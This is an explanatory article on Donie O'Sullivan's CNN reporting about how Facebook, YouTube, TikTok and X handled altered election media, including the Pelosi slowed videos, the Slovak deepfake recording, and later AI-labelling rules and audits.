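# Donie O'Sullivan's CNN reporting on how platforms police faked election content

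## Who Donie O'Sullivan is and what platforms can do about a fake

Donie O'Sullivan is a senior correspondent at CNN, where he covers politics, technology and online misinformation. Some of his reporting examines how Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) treat manipulated media about elections, meaning misleading video, audio or images that someone has altered or generated. Each company writes its own rules on such material and decides when a post breaks them. O'Sullivan follows particular fakes and reports what the companies did about them.

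CNN (2024) announced O'Sullivan's promotion to senior correspondent on 31 July 2024. He had joined the network in 2016 as a producer on its Social Discovery team, which finds and verifies social media material from breaking news, and then became a technology reporter with CNN Business, covering how social media companies handled misinformation, hate and extremism. He was also on the team that uncovered several Russian government-linked campaigns aimed at Americans before the 2016 presidential election. *Donie O'Sullivan*, a short profile by the journalism institute Poynter, gives his main subject as the "real-world effects of online misinformation". In covering it, he travelled around the country before the 2020 election to ask how conspiracy theories were shaping voters' attitudes, and he reported live from the grounds of the US Capitol during the attack on 6 January 2021.

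Reporting on platform rules is only one part of O'Sullivan's career, and lately not the largest. CNN's 2024 announcement emphasizes his work on conspiracy theories, extremism and radicalization. His speakers' bureau profile, Harry Walker Agency's *Donie O'Sullivan*, describes him as the host of the CNN programme *Devoted* and as a reporter on why facts alone do not change minds.

### The stories and how he reports them

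Three CNN stories with his name attached deal directly with how platforms handled a political fake. The credit differs from one to the next.

- 3 August 2020: *Another fake Pelosi video goes viral on Facebook*. CNN's Reliable Sources newsletter, which Election Law Blog quotes, calls this O'Sullivan's story. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact gives the title and date.
- Early 2024: *A fake recording of a candidate saying he'd rigged the election went viral*, by Devine, O'Sullivan and Lyngaas. This is a shared byline, with Curt Devine named first and Sean Lyngaas third.
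- September 2024: *Elon Musk's attacks on Kamala Harris become more unhinged*, by O'Sullivan. He is the only writer, and CNN labels the piece "Analysis", which signals that it contains his own judgement as well as reporting. The label tends to drop off in retelling: the news site Mediaite, in its article about the piece, calls it a "damning new report".

CNN also covered an earlier Pelosi video in May 2019. Its article on the delay in Facebook's fact-checking (CNN, 2019) has no byline, and neither does FOX6's *Fake 'Drunk Pelosi' videos spread on social media* (2019), which relies on CNN's interviews. Both are useful evidence about the platforms but don't count as O'Sullivan's work.

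The 2020 story shows his method most fully. It starts with a clip that is already spreading, here a doctored video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the video for CNN and found that someone had edited it and slowed it down. Even a hostile account, NewsBusters' *Liberal Media Goes Bananas Over Nancy Pelosi Deepfake Video … Again*, repeats that finding without disputing it. CNN then asked the companies what their rules required and reported what they did. According to The Day's *Another fake Pelosi video goes viral on Facebook*, TikTok's software had already flagged the clip as spam and limited its reach. After CNN got in touch, the company removed it under its synthetic media policy.

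The two later stories use parts of this method. The story about the Slovak recording says that AI produced the audio but names no forensic examiner. Its evidence on the platforms comes from the candidate whose voice was imitated, a former Interior Ministry official who had run a centre against disinformation, and a statement by Meta, Facebook's parent company. For the same story, CNN asked election officials in all 50 US states how they were preparing for such fakes and got answers from 33. For the Musk analysis, O'Sullivan compared an AI-generated image of Harris with X's own rule, checked the post for a correction, and asked X for comment but got no reply.

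All of this reporting covers individual incidents, so nobody can work out from it how often a platform enforces its rules. The fakes had already gone viral, so the stories are bound to over-represent cases that a platform caught late or missed. A reporter's call can also change the outcome, as it apparently did at TikTok.

A systematic count starts from a list of posts and checks each one. The Irish Times' *Online platforms did not remove disinformation posts during 2025 presidential election* (2026) covers one such count in Ireland. Researchers flagged 85 items as electoral disinformation, and the platforms acted on 13 of them, about 15 percent. The count gives a rate, which three news stories cannot, although it covers only the posts the researchers chose to flag.

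### What a platform can do

The most drastic response is to remove the post for everyone. YouTube removed the 2019 Pelosi video, telling CNN that it broke the company's policies. Removal deals with one upload at a time unless the company also looks for copies, and FOX6 found copies of the video still circulating on Facebook and Twitter that evening.

A platform that demotes a post leaves it up but shows it to fewer people. In 2019 Facebook declined to take down some fake videos on Instagram, which it owns. A spokesperson told ABC News that if fact-checkers marked the videos false, Instagram would filter them out of its Explore and hashtag pages, where users come across accounts they do not follow. Users could still find the videos by going to the accounts that posted them.

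A label is a notice on a post saying that it is AI-generated, altered or disputed. Twitter introduced a "manipulated media" label, and one of its first uses, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021), was on a segment by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel that used manipulated video to mock Vice President Mike Pence. Labels can therefore be applied to jokes as well as smears, but this matters less than it would with removal because viewers can still see the clip.

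A disclosure rule requires the uploader or advertiser to declare the alteration. *Platforms' Policies on AI-Manipulated and Generated Misinformation* (Miguel, 2023) describes TikTok's version, which told users to mark realistic AI-made scenes with a sticker or caption such as "synthetic" or "not real". Someone who sets out to deceive voters has little reason to comply, but the rule gives the platform grounds to act against an undeclared fake without having to decide whether it did any harm.

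The last option is to let users add the correction. On X, volunteers in the Community Notes programme can write short notes to appear under misleading posts. In July 2024, after Musk shared a parody advertisement with a cloned version of Harris's voice, some volunteers proposed marking his post as manipulated. No such notice had appeared on the post when ABC News published *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*.

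Companies often combine these measures. Facebook left the August 2020 Pelosi video up with a "partly false" label, and told CNN that it promotes posts less widely once its fact-checkers have marked them false.

### How a fact-check or a note takes effect

From 2016, Facebook relied on outside fact-checking organisations to rate whether posts were true, rather than judging this itself. PolitiFact, one of the partners, says that only signatories to the International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles could take part, and mentions "a notable carveout for politicians" in Facebook's policies.

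In 2019, a fact-checker would investigate a post, publish an article about it, and then use a Facebook tool to match the article to the post. If the fact-checker rated the post "false", Facebook's algorithm automatically showed it less often in people's news feeds. Facebook also notified users who had shared or tried to share the post, and added a message to it with links to the fact-checks. Facebook said it treated copies the same way.

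The process was quick once fact-checkers had rated a post, but the rating took time because they had to do their own reporting. For an altered video, that meant finding audio and forensics experts willing to confirm that it had been altered. Until they finished, the post's reach was not limited. Even a completed rating could not get a post removed, because Facebook had no rule that posts must be true. CNN quotes Monika Bickert, then a Facebook vice president, defending this as a way of letting people make "informed choices about what to believe". Jason Kint, who headed a trade body for digital publishers, replied that waiting half a day for third parties hardly amounted to taking action. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the fact-checking programme in the United States.

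X opened Community Notes to users worldwide in December 2022. *The spread of synthetic media on X* (Corsi, Marino and Wong, 2024) uses data starting from that month to measure how much AI-generated media turns up in the posts the programme covers. Contributors, rather than professional fact-checkers, write the notes and rate one another's, and most notes never reach the public. X looks for agreement between raters who usually disagree, because if a simple majority of "helpful" ratings were enough, a large group on one political side could push through whatever it liked.

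It does this with a statistical model whose code it has published. In its basic form, the model predicts each rating like this:

rating ≈ average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The model infers raters' viewpoint numbers from their past ratings, without any data on their politics, and places people who tend to like the same notes close together. If everyone on one side rates a note helpful and everyone on the other side rejects it, the viewpoint term accounts for nearly all of the split, so the helpfulness score stays low and X does not show the note. If raters from both sides approve, viewpoint cannot explain the ratings, so the helpfulness score rises, and X shows the note under the post once the score passes a set threshold.

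The design makes partisan abuse difficult, but it can also keep an accurate note hidden when one camp will not endorse it or too few people have rated it yet. The fakes that matter most in an election are also the most likely to split raters along party lines. O'Sullivan reported that no note appeared on Musk's Harris image, but someone may have written one that stayed hidden.

### Why the kind of fake matters

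A deepfake is realistic fake video, audio or imagery of a person made with AI. A cheap fake misleads by simple means, such as slowing a clip down or rearranging it. People often confuse the two. The NewsBusters headline, for example, calls the Pelosi video a deepfake, although it was made with ordinary editing. Lerman (2020), in *Video of Pelosi tearing up Trump speech brings renewed attention to 'cheapfakes'*, describes another cheap fake, tweeted by President Donald Trump, in which Pelosi seems to rip up his State of the Union speech repeatedly while he honours guests. She did tear up her copy, but not while he was honouring them.

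The distinction decided cases because Facebook wrote it into its rules. The deepfake ban it announced in January 2020 applied only to video that was the product of AI. The editing also had to be something an ordinary viewer would not notice and that would mislead people into thinking someone had said words they never said. The ban exempted parody and video edited only to cut words or change their order. A slowed-down clip meets neither condition, because it slurs the speaker's words without changing them and involves no AI. Fortune (2020) pointed this out about the 2019 Pelosi video when the ban came in.

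Other companies' rules also covered fakes made without AI. By November 2023, according to Miguel, TikTok's rules covered material "edited, spliced, or combined" in a way that might mislead people about real events, and YouTube banned content doctored to mislead where there was a serious risk of egregious harm. In 2019, Farid thought the cruder fakes pointed to the larger threat, because too many people are willing to believe the worst of those they disagree with. On that view, Facebook's ban left the more common kind of fake to its fact-checkers.

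Platforms also generally hold paid advertisements to stricter rules than posts that users upload for free. When a fact-checker debunked an ordinary Facebook post, for example, Meta left it up with a label and reduced its reach, but its advertising standards prohibited the same content in an ad.

In November 2023 Meta also announced a disclosure rule for 2024 covering advertisements about elections, politics and social issues. Advertisers would have to disclose any realistic image, video or audio that they had digitally created or altered to show a real person saying or doing something they had not said or done, a realistic person who does not exist, or an event that never happened. They would also have to disclose altered footage of real events, whether or not they had used AI to alter it. The rule did not cover unpaid Facebook posts. YouTube announced a disclosure rule the same month that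 applied to ordinary uploads too, and it promised a more prominent label on videos about sensitive topics such as elections.

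## The altered Nancy Pelosi videos of 2019 and 2020

The video in O'Sullivan's August 2020 story was the second altered clip of Pelosi to go viral on Facebook in little more than a year. After the first, in May 2019, Facebook came under heavy pressure to take such videos down, but it responded with a new rule that allowed them to stay up.

### The 2019 video

On 22 May 2019 Pelosi spoke at an event run by the Center for American Progress, a think tank. At 1:29 p.m. Eastern time that day, a group called Politics WatchDog posted a video of the speech on Facebook that someone had slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words. Axios' *Altered Pelosi video spreading on social media* (2019) noted that the editor had preserved the pitch of her voice, which slowing a recording normally lowers. Farid put the slowdown at "almost 75%". He presumably meant that the video ran at about three quarters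 of normal speed, because at a quarter of normal speed the alteration would have been obvious.

According to CNN's unsigned timeline, Facebook began demoting the video after 9 p.m. on 23 May, about 32 hours after it went up. A fact-check by Lead Stories, one of Facebook's partners, triggered the demotion. Meanwhile, other users were uploading their own versions, and Lead Stories counted as many as 17 distinct copies across Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. YouTube took the video down. Facebook left it up with links to the fact-checks, and Twitter left it up and told reporters it had nothing to share.

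Journalists were involved in almost every step. YouTube acted after Axios asked its parent company, Google, for comment. The Guardian, as quoted by Political Wire (2019), reported that Facebook acted only after inquiries from The Washington Post, which broke the story. Facebook had left the judgement to outside fact-checkers. The first of their articles to be published, *Video Does NOT Show House Speaker Pelosi Drunk As A Skunk* (Duke, 2019), largely repeats the Post's findings and credits the newspaper's video analysis with the "heavy lifting".

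Lead Stories nevertheless says its work was effective in slowing the video's spread, and it titled its analysis of the case *That Fake 'Drunk Pelosi' Video Was A Dud*. One version on Facebook had almost 2.5 million views by Friday morning, 24 May, about half a day after the demotion began. PolitiFact (2019) reports 2.8 million as of Memorial Day, the following Monday. If both figures refer to the same upload, the video gained only about 300,000 views over the long weekend, which fits Lead Stories' claim. But viral videos usually fade within days anyway, and nobody knows how this one would have done without the demotion. About nine tenths of the views had also come by that Friday morning, so even a very effective demotion could have prevented only a small part of the total. BNN Bloomberg (2020) reported that Facebook later said it had moved too slowly.

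Daniel Funke, writing for Poynter (2019), criticized American journalists for treating the video as a "litmus test" for the state of political information online. He argued that fact-checkers deal with lightly edited videos all the time and that only this one's reach was unusual. TribLive's reporting supports this, since a conservative YouTube channel had posted another Pelosi speech earlier the same month, also slowed until she seemed to slur. Funke also thought reporters who kept asking why the video was still up should have known that Facebook had never had a rule against false posts. He worried about asking one of the world's largest companies to remove whatever it judged untrue, and he quoted Angela Chen of MIT Technology Review on how hard it would be to write a rule that caught the Pelosi video and spared "other forms of mockery, satire, or dissent".

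Funke disclosed that his employer had a stake in the matter, because Poynter's fact-checking network certifies the organisations that Facebook works with. His argument is good against demanding removal but much weaker as an excuse for the 32 hours. Funke himself passed on a suggestion from a former colleague, Alexios Mantzarlis, that Facebook could set up a rapid-response team to demote hoaxes that were spreading faster than fact-checkers could work.

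### The rule Facebook wrote

In January 2020 Facebook announced its ban on deepfakes. The policy text, reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020), joins its two conditions with "And", so the ban covered only videos that both deceived viewers about someone's words and used AI. Facebook told Reuters that the 2019 Pelosi video "does not meet the standards of this policy and would not be removed", as Raina (2020) reported.

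Monika Bickert, the Facebook vice president who had defended the company on CNN, explained the thinking behind the policy to a House subcommittee on 8 January. She said the company had designed it to prohibit "the most sophisticated attempts to mislead people" (Bickert, 2020, *Testimony of Monika Bickert*). Cruder fakes would still go to fact-checkers. Facebook had more than 50 of them around the world for the hundreds of millions of pieces of content shared each week. Software chose what they would see first, partly by looking for comments from users expressing disbelief. People can only leave such comments after seeing a post, so a fake probably had to find an audience before it moved up the queue.

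Farid, whose lab had worked with Facebook on deepfakes, told The Washington Post that the new policy was too "narrowly construed" (quoted in Counter Extremism Project, *Facebook bans deepfakes, but new policy may not cover controversial Pelosi video*, 2020). He had a new example seven months later.

### The August 2020 story

At a news conference on 20 May 2020, a reporter asked Pelosi whether it was appropriate for President Trump to use Twitter to accuse television host Joe Scarborough of murder. Someone later slowed down her answer and cut parts of it. *Video Does NOT Show Nancy Pelosi 'Blowed Out Of Her Mind'* (Duke, 2020) includes a transcript with the missing words restored. In the original, Pelosi calls Trump's conduct "completely inappropriate" and then likens him to a child who comes indoors with mud on his pants. The edited version drops the first part, so the comparison lacks context,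 and a moment later she struggles to find the word "confabulator". The cuts probably did as much as the slowing to make her look confused.

The clip came from TikTok. A Facebook user who went by Will Allen posted it, writing in the caption that Pelosi was "blowed out of her mind" and betting that Facebook would take it down. He told commenters that it was real. In *Another doctored video of Nancy Pelosi goes viral on Facebook*, CBS News reported that he said he had not made the clip but had found it "somewhere on the interweb", and that he said of Pelosi, "she is my enemy".

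CNN was the first to report on the video, according to The Hill's *Facebook places ‘partly false’ label on fake Pelosi video that went viral*. O'Sullivan wrote in the opening of his story, which Election Law Blog reproduces, that the video had been circulating on Facebook since Thursday, 30 July, and had passed 2 million views by Sunday night. Facebook's fact-checkers rated it "partly false" that Sunday. O'Sullivan added that it was still getting hundreds of thousands of views, according to CNN's Reliable Sources newsletter.

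Sources disagree on the date of the Facebook post. Duke and The Hill date it to Saturday, 1 August, which would shorten the delay from about three days to one. The Day, which carries Washington Post reporting, agrees with CNN on Thursday. Either way, the video had more than 2 million views by the end of the day Facebook added its label.

The four platforms worked from different rules and did different things with the same clip:

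| Platform | Rule | Action | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Remove only AI-made video that misleads people about someone's words; leave other fakes to fact-checkers | Left the clip up, labelled it "partly false", demoted it and notified people who had shared it | Sunday 2 August, after Lead Stories' rating |
| TikTok | A "synthetic media policy" | Limited the clip's reach, then removed it | Limited its reach before CNN's inquiry; removed it afterwards |
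| Twitter | No deceptive sharing of manipulated media likely to cause harm; Twitter may label or remove it | Removed the clip | After CNN's inquiry on Sunday |
| YouTube | Remove videos that break its policies once someone flags them (its 2019 statement) | Removed the clip | After CNN's inquiry on Sunday |

At least on TikTok, the removal was less impressive than it sounds. The copy there had 37,000 views, according to Atienza (2020), in *Viral Video Claims To Show Nancy Pelosi Slurring Her Speech*, less than 2 percent of the Facebook total. TikTok's rule also seems to have been less developed at the time than the phrase "synthetic media policy" suggests. On 5 August, two days after CNN's story, Pappas (2020), in *Combating misinformation and election interference on TikTok*, announced clearer policies on misleading content, including an explicit ban on synthetic or manipulated content that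 could cause harm by "distorting the truth of events". Vanessa Pappas, who ran TikTok in the United States, said the existing guidelines had already "broadly covered" such material, Engadget's *TikTok bans deepfakes to fight misinformation and election meddling* reported.

### Why Facebook left the clip up

A Facebook spokesman said that the video did not violate the company's policy, and he was right under the rule's wording. Like the 2019 clip, the video involved no AI and did not make Pelosi appear to say words she had not said. The Day's summary makes the rule look broader than it was by saying that the policy "also prohibits" AI-made video, as though either condition were enough, when the rule required both.

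Farid objected to the rule itself, not to the reading of it. He told the Post it was "bizarre" for Facebook to have a policy against misleading media but define so narrowly how someone must have made it. He said this video was clearly manipulated, clearly not satire or parody, and clearly intended to impugn Pelosi. Viewers who believe a fake are equally deceived whether its maker used a neural network or just changed the video's speed.

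Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that since 2019 the company had updated its policy "to make explicit the kind of manipulated media we will remove". He also pointed to the demotion and warnings that follow a fact-check. He gave no reason for limiting removal to media manipulated with AI.

Facebook could have argued, as Chen did, that a rule against every misleading edit would also catch a lot of satire and ordinary political mockery. But its deepfake rule already exempted parody and satire, so Facebook was prepared to tell jokes from deceptions when AI was involved. It might have answered that deepfakes were still rare in 2020, as Bickert had testified, while moderators would have had to make that judgment about crude edits constantly. That is a fair argument about workload, but it doesn't show that crude edits do less harm, and Farid has the stronger argument on that point. Meta's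 Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, criticised the same rule in 2024.

### What CNN's call changed

TikTok, Twitter and YouTube all removed the clip after CNN asked about it, but the order of events doesn't prove that they removed it because CNN asked. Any of them might have taken it down a day later without prompting. TikTok had already restricted the clip as spam, although spam is a different complaint from deception and might never have led to removal. CNN's inquiry may also have had the same effect as a report that any user could have filed.

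Twitter left the 2019 video up after reporters asked about it. In February 2020 it introduced a rule against manipulated media, and that August it removed the 2020 video after CNN called. YouTube removed the altered videos in both years, saying in 2019 that the video broke its existing policies. Facebook took reporters' questions in both years and removed neither video. Journalists' calls seem to have hurried platforms into applying rules they already had, and to have achieved much less where no rule covered the video. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only two incidents and the second happened in a presidential election year, when every platform was under closer watch.

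CNN's call may have led Facebook to add the label sooner. CNN made its inquiries on Sunday. Lead Stories took its screenshot of the post at about 3:12 that afternoon, Eastern time, and Facebook added the label the same day. None of the accounts makes clear whether the fact-checkers had started work before CNN got in touch. If they had, the system was working as Facebook intended, though slowly. Otherwise, a reporter had again alerted Facebook to an altered video, as the Post apparently did in 2019.

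### Twitter's labels on Trump's posts

Twitter had already applied its new rule to President Trump before the second Pelosi clip appeared. On 18 June 2020, Trump tweeted a one-minute video that began with footage of a Black toddler running from a white one, under a fake CNN caption about a "racist baby". The video then showed the children hugging, implying that CNN had hidden the ending, but CNN had covered the full version in 2019. GBH (2020) reported that Twitter labelled the tweet "manipulated media" after finding that the video had been deceptively doctored in a way "likely to cause harm".

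According to an unsigned report by CNN, the target of the fake, this was Twitter's third action against Trump in a month. In May the company had labelled two of his tweets on mail-in ballots, and he had responded with an executive order aimed at social media companies. Twitter then marked another of his tweets as glorifying violence. The video drew millions of views in under two hours. It credited an account known for pro-Trump memes and parodies, so Twitter was labelling something that many of his supporters would have taken as a joke.

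The label left the video in place, but Twitter and Facebook soon took it down over a copyright complaint, according to WHYY's *Facebook and Twitter remove 'racist baby' video posted by Trump* (2020). Twitter also labelled a doctored clip of Joe Biden that Trump posted, according to Snopes (2020). The rule allowed Twitter to label or remove a video. It labelled the president's videos but removed the Pelosi clip, and its public statement on the June label, that it would "give people more context", does not explain how it chose between the two.

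## The fake Slovak recording and the turn to AI labels

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, an AI-generated recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-Western party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a journalist about rigging the vote. Unlike the Pelosi clips, it was a deepfake, but Facebook's deepfake rule may not have covered it either, because the fake part was the audio.

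Devine and colleagues published their CNN investigation early the next year and presented the case as a warning for the 2024 US presidential election. The story doesn't show which parts O'Sullivan, the second of its three writers, reported.

### How the platforms handled the recording

The recording surfaced on Telegram, a lightly moderated messaging app, and soon reached TikTok, YouTube and Facebook. In a second fake, Šimečka talked about raising the price of beer. Šimečka told CNN that his team and others had complained to the platforms and the police.

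All the story's details about how the platforms compared come from Daniel Milo, who ran the Slovak Interior Ministry's centre against disinformation until December 2023. He said that TikTok and YouTube deleted copies outright, while Facebook deleted some, marked others as false and left the rest alone. Milo was in office when the recording spread, so he was well placed to know, but he also had some interest in blaming the platforms, since countering such fakes was his centre's job. The story doesn't say how many copies each company found or missed, so even if Milo is right, TikTok and YouTube may have missed many.

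Meta replied that its fact-checkers review misinformation, including AI-generated content, and that it labels and demotes what they rate false. It did not say why some posts with the recording had no such label. There are two possible explanations, though both are guesses. Facebook's software may have failed to recognise reposted copies. Several Slovak politicians also shared the recording, and fact-checkers may not have been allowed to rate their posts because of Facebook's fact-checking exemption for politicians, which PolitiFact had mentioned in describing the programme.

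The timing made any correction harder because Slovak rules impose a 48-hour silence before the polls open, during which the media and politicians are supposed to stay quiet about the election. Šimečka and the journalist, Monika Tódová of the newspaper Denník N, immediately called the recording fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation, according to a Wired report quoted in Schneier's *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia*. But the fact-check of the 2019 Pelosi video took about 32 hours to get the video demoted, and a similar delay in Slovakia would have used up two thirds of the silence period.

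Estimates of the audience differ by roughly a factor of ten. Milo thought that hundreds of thousands of people saw posts containing the audio. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023), which traced the recording's spread, reported that tens of thousands heard it. Part of the gap may be due to people who saw a post without playing the audio.

### Who made it, and whether it changed the result

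Nobody has established who made the recording. IPI, a press freedom organisation, dates one early post to 12:05 a.m. on 28 September, on the Telegram channel of Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister and one of Slovakia's best-known pro-Kremlin politicians. Milo told CNN that he believed the fake was part of a Russian influence campaign. Janis Sarts, who directed a NATO-accredited research centre on strategic communications, said there was no known evidence that it came from Russia. He also pointed out that just over an hour before the fake surfaced, Russia's foreign intelligence service had publicly accused the United States of trying to tilt the election towards Šimečka's party. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't identify the maker. The Telegram post doesn't either, because Harabin may have got the recording from someone else. CNN reported both men's views and left the question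 open.

Its opening is less careful about the vote. It goes straight from the recordings going viral to Šimečka's defeat by Robert Fico, a more Russia-friendly opponent, and only then says it is uncertain how many votes they swayed. Šimečka said there was no way to know whether the fake had changed the outcome, though it "probably had some effect".

Other coverage went further and asked whether this was the first election that deepfakes had swung. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, call that idea reductive. Supporters of the idea had pointed partly to exit polls that showed Šimečka ahead, but De Nadal and Jančárik answer that many of Fico's voters distrusted pollsters and would not talk to them, so the polls probably understated his vote. The gap between the exit polls and the result also cannot measure the recording's effect. Exit pollsters question people who have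 just voted, and the recording had been out for two days by then, so the polls would already have reflected any votes it changed.

De Nadal and Jančárik also describe a country where it was easy to believe an election was rigged. Only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote, and more than half believed disinformation about election manipulation. Fico said nothing about the recording, while other prominent politicians shared it. These conditions make it less likely that the fake won the election by itself, but they could also have made it more persuasive, and De Nadal and Jančárik do not dismiss its influence. Another paper, *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, asserts that the recording played a key role in bringing disenchanted voters to the polls, but calls its analysis speculative because data is lacking. Settling the matter would take evidence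 of who heard the recording and how they had intended to vote.

### The survey of US states

Most of the 33 states that answered CNN's questions about deepfakes described existing programmes against misinformation or cyber threats. Fewer than half cited training, policies or programmes designed for election deepfakes. New Mexico was planning exercises with local officials, while Idaho said it had taken no specific action. The other 17 states did not answer. States with little to report may have been less likely to reply, so states overall could have been less prepared than the answers suggest.

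CNN named five states that regulated election deepfakes in early 2024: California, Michigan, Minnesota, Texas and Washington. By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed a law on AI-generated media that applies to political advertising, according to the legal alert *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). These laws most commonly require a clear notice in the ad.

### The Biden video and the gap in Meta's rule

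On 5 February 2024, Meta's Oversight Board ruled on an altered video of President Joe Biden. Brian Fung has the sole byline on CNN's story, *Manipulated Biden video can remain online, Meta's Oversight Board rules* (Fung, 2024), and O'Sullivan is credited at the end as a contributor. The original footage showed Biden placing an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest. Someone had edited it so that he seemed to touch her repeatedly and inappropriately. A user reported the altered video, Meta left it up, and the user appealed.

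The Oversight Board agreed with Meta that the video could stay. Meta's rule still had the two conditions announced in 2020, and the video met neither because it was a cheap fake and didn't make Biden appear to say anything he hadn't said. But the Board called the policy "incoherent" and said it focused on how people made fakes rather than the harm the fakes might do. Michael McConnell, the Board's co-chair, was most worried that the policy omitted audio, which he described as one of the most potent forms of electoral disinformation around the world.

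Fung's story presents the decision mainly as a demand to close a loophole, which is accurate but incomplete. The Board also wanted Meta to label manipulated media that broke no other rule instead of removing it. It was also uneasy about demotion, because Meta demoted posts without telling users or letting them appeal. So the Board was asking for a rule that covered many more fakes but treated them less severely. Meta has to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its policy recommendations.

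Neither the Board nor CNN said how the old rule would have applied to the Slovak recording, so what follows is inference. The recording was AI-made and had Šimečka saying things he never said, but as audio it fell outside the rule, as the Wired report also concluded. If so, the rule did not require Facebook to remove any copies. However, according to IPI's *Deepfake audio of Denník N journalist offers worrying example of AI abuse*, people were sharing a video that contained the audio clip. A moderator could perhaps have treated that file as an AI-altered video, in which case Facebook should have removed every copy. Milo describes Facebook removing some copies and leaving others, which fits neither reading. Facebook may have removed those copies under a different rule, such as one on interfering with voting, or its moderators may have disagreed.

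### From removal to labels

Meta accepted much of the Board's advice. Miguel (2024) records that on 5 April 2024 Meta announced more labels and fewer removals. From May it would put "Made with AI" on images, video and audio if the uploader declared them AI-made or the file carried an industry-standard AI marker. From July it would stop removing content solely because it was manipulated. YouTube introduced its tool for declaring realistic altered content on 18 March, and TikTok said on 9 May that it would start automatically labelling AI content made on other services.

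Automatic labels like these work only if the AI tool attaches a record of the file's origin and the platform reads that record on upload. If a forger uses a tool that attaches nothing, the platform must either trust the uploader to disclose the use of AI or detect it itself, and Miguel found that the companies were making little effort to detect it. She also argued that labels should accompany tougher measures against harmful fakes, not replace them.

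The table's rules for ordinary posts come from the platforms, as quoted in *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (O'Brien and Culloty, 2026). The current advertising rule comes from Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*.

| Where | Rule announced in 2023 or 2024 | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram posts | Label AI content that the uploader declares or that carries a marker; add context to high-risk fakes | Meta "may" label realistic images, video or audio, created or altered digitally, that carry a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter |
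| Political ads on Meta | Advertisers declare realistic media that they have digitally created or altered to show something false | Advertisers declare such media only if they used third-party generative AI tools; Meta has also run automatic detection since 1 June 2026 |
| YouTube videos | Uploaders declare realistic altered or AI-made content | The same; YouTube may add the label itself and penalise repeat offenders |
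| TikTok videos | Users declare realistic AI content; TikTok labels some automatically | Users label realistic AI-made or edited scenes; AI content that misleads about matters of public importance is banned |

YouTube, which Google owns, also has a separate disclosure rule for political advertising, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. In autumn 2025 Google and Meta decided to stop accepting political ads in the European Union rather than comply with a new EU law on labelling, targeting and archiving them. Google has reportedly accepted some in Hungary despite its ban, according to O'Brien and Culloty. Meta makes an exception for voting information from election authorities.

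Facebook could label the Slovak recording under its current rules, because they cover realistic-sounding audio. The rules could also apply to the Biden video and the slowed Pelosi clips, since "altered" no longer has to mean altered with AI. But Meta would not have to label any of them, and it would need another rule to remove them. A label alone would be a milder response to the Slovak recording than the one Milo credits to TikTok and YouTube in 2023.

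By contrast, Meta has narrowed its advertising rule. The rule used to cover anything "digitally created or altered" to mislead in the listed ways, but Meta replaced those words with "created or edited using third-party generative AI tools" in the same revision that announced automatic detection. A campaign that slows down an opponent's speech with ordinary editing software therefore no longer has to declare it. The Board had called this distinction by method misguided two years earlier. The new detector's label is also easy to miss, because viewers have to open a three-dot menu on the ad and go to "About this Ad" to see it.

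### How the labels worked in practice

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, tested the new labels shortly before the 2024 US election. Frances-Wright and Meyer (2024), in *Platforms fail to label and remove AI-generated and manipulated election content*, took 12 fakes that the press had already debunked and looked for copies on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, X and TikTok. They found 154 copies that the platforms had neither removed nor properly labelled. Ordinary reverse image searches turned up many copies, so it is hard for the companies to argue that they could not have found them.

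The audit shows that failures were easy to find but not how common they were, because nobody counted the copies the platforms had caught. The 154 posts had 51 million impressions, not counting Facebook and Instagram, where no figures were available. More than half apparently came from one fake video on X, in which a cloned voice makes Biden appear to swear after leaving the race. X had not changed its AI rules in 2024, so the impression count is weak evidence about the labels at Meta, YouTube and TikTok. The number of unlabelled copies is better evidence.

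O'Brien and Culloty's evidence comes closer to a controlled test. Their organisation, EDMO Ireland, monitors disinformation, and during the Irish presidential election of October 2025 it reported posts directly to the platforms through a channel set up under an EU code of conduct. X had left the code in 2023 and took no part. EDMO Ireland reported 85 items of electoral disinformation, and the platforms acted on 13. It also reported 26 AI-generated items, and the platforms acted on half of those.

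| Platform | Electoral disinformation: acted on / reported | AI-generated items: acted on / reported |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 0 / 13 | 8 / 9 |
| TikTok | 12 / 30 | 5 / 10 |
| Facebook and Instagram | 1 / 37 | 0 / 5 |
| LinkedIn | 0 / 5 | 0 / 2 |

YouTube acted on almost every AI item, usually by adding a label, and on none of the false claims, which included videos saying that the election was rigged. To label a video, a moderator only has to decide whether someone used AI to make it look real, but to act on a claim about the nomination process, a moderator has to decide that it is false and harmful enough to break a rule. YouTube said none of the false claims broke its rules. It may have been right, since those rules focus on matters such as how and whether people can vote. The 15 percent figure therefore mixes posts that broke a rule with posts that the researchers thought should have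 broken one. A better sign of poor enforcement is that TikTok removed one of five posts making essentially the same false claim and could not explain why it left the other four.

Meta's handling of false posts in Ireland undercuts the answer it gave CNN in 2024. It still had a fact-checking partner there, TheJournal, which had debunked a quote about the election falsely attributed to a High Court judge. EDMO Ireland sent Meta six posts with versions of the claim, along with the fact-check. Meta took no action and said the posts did not violate its terms. The posts were not deepfakes, but they were the sort of falsehood Meta had said its fact-checkers would deal with.

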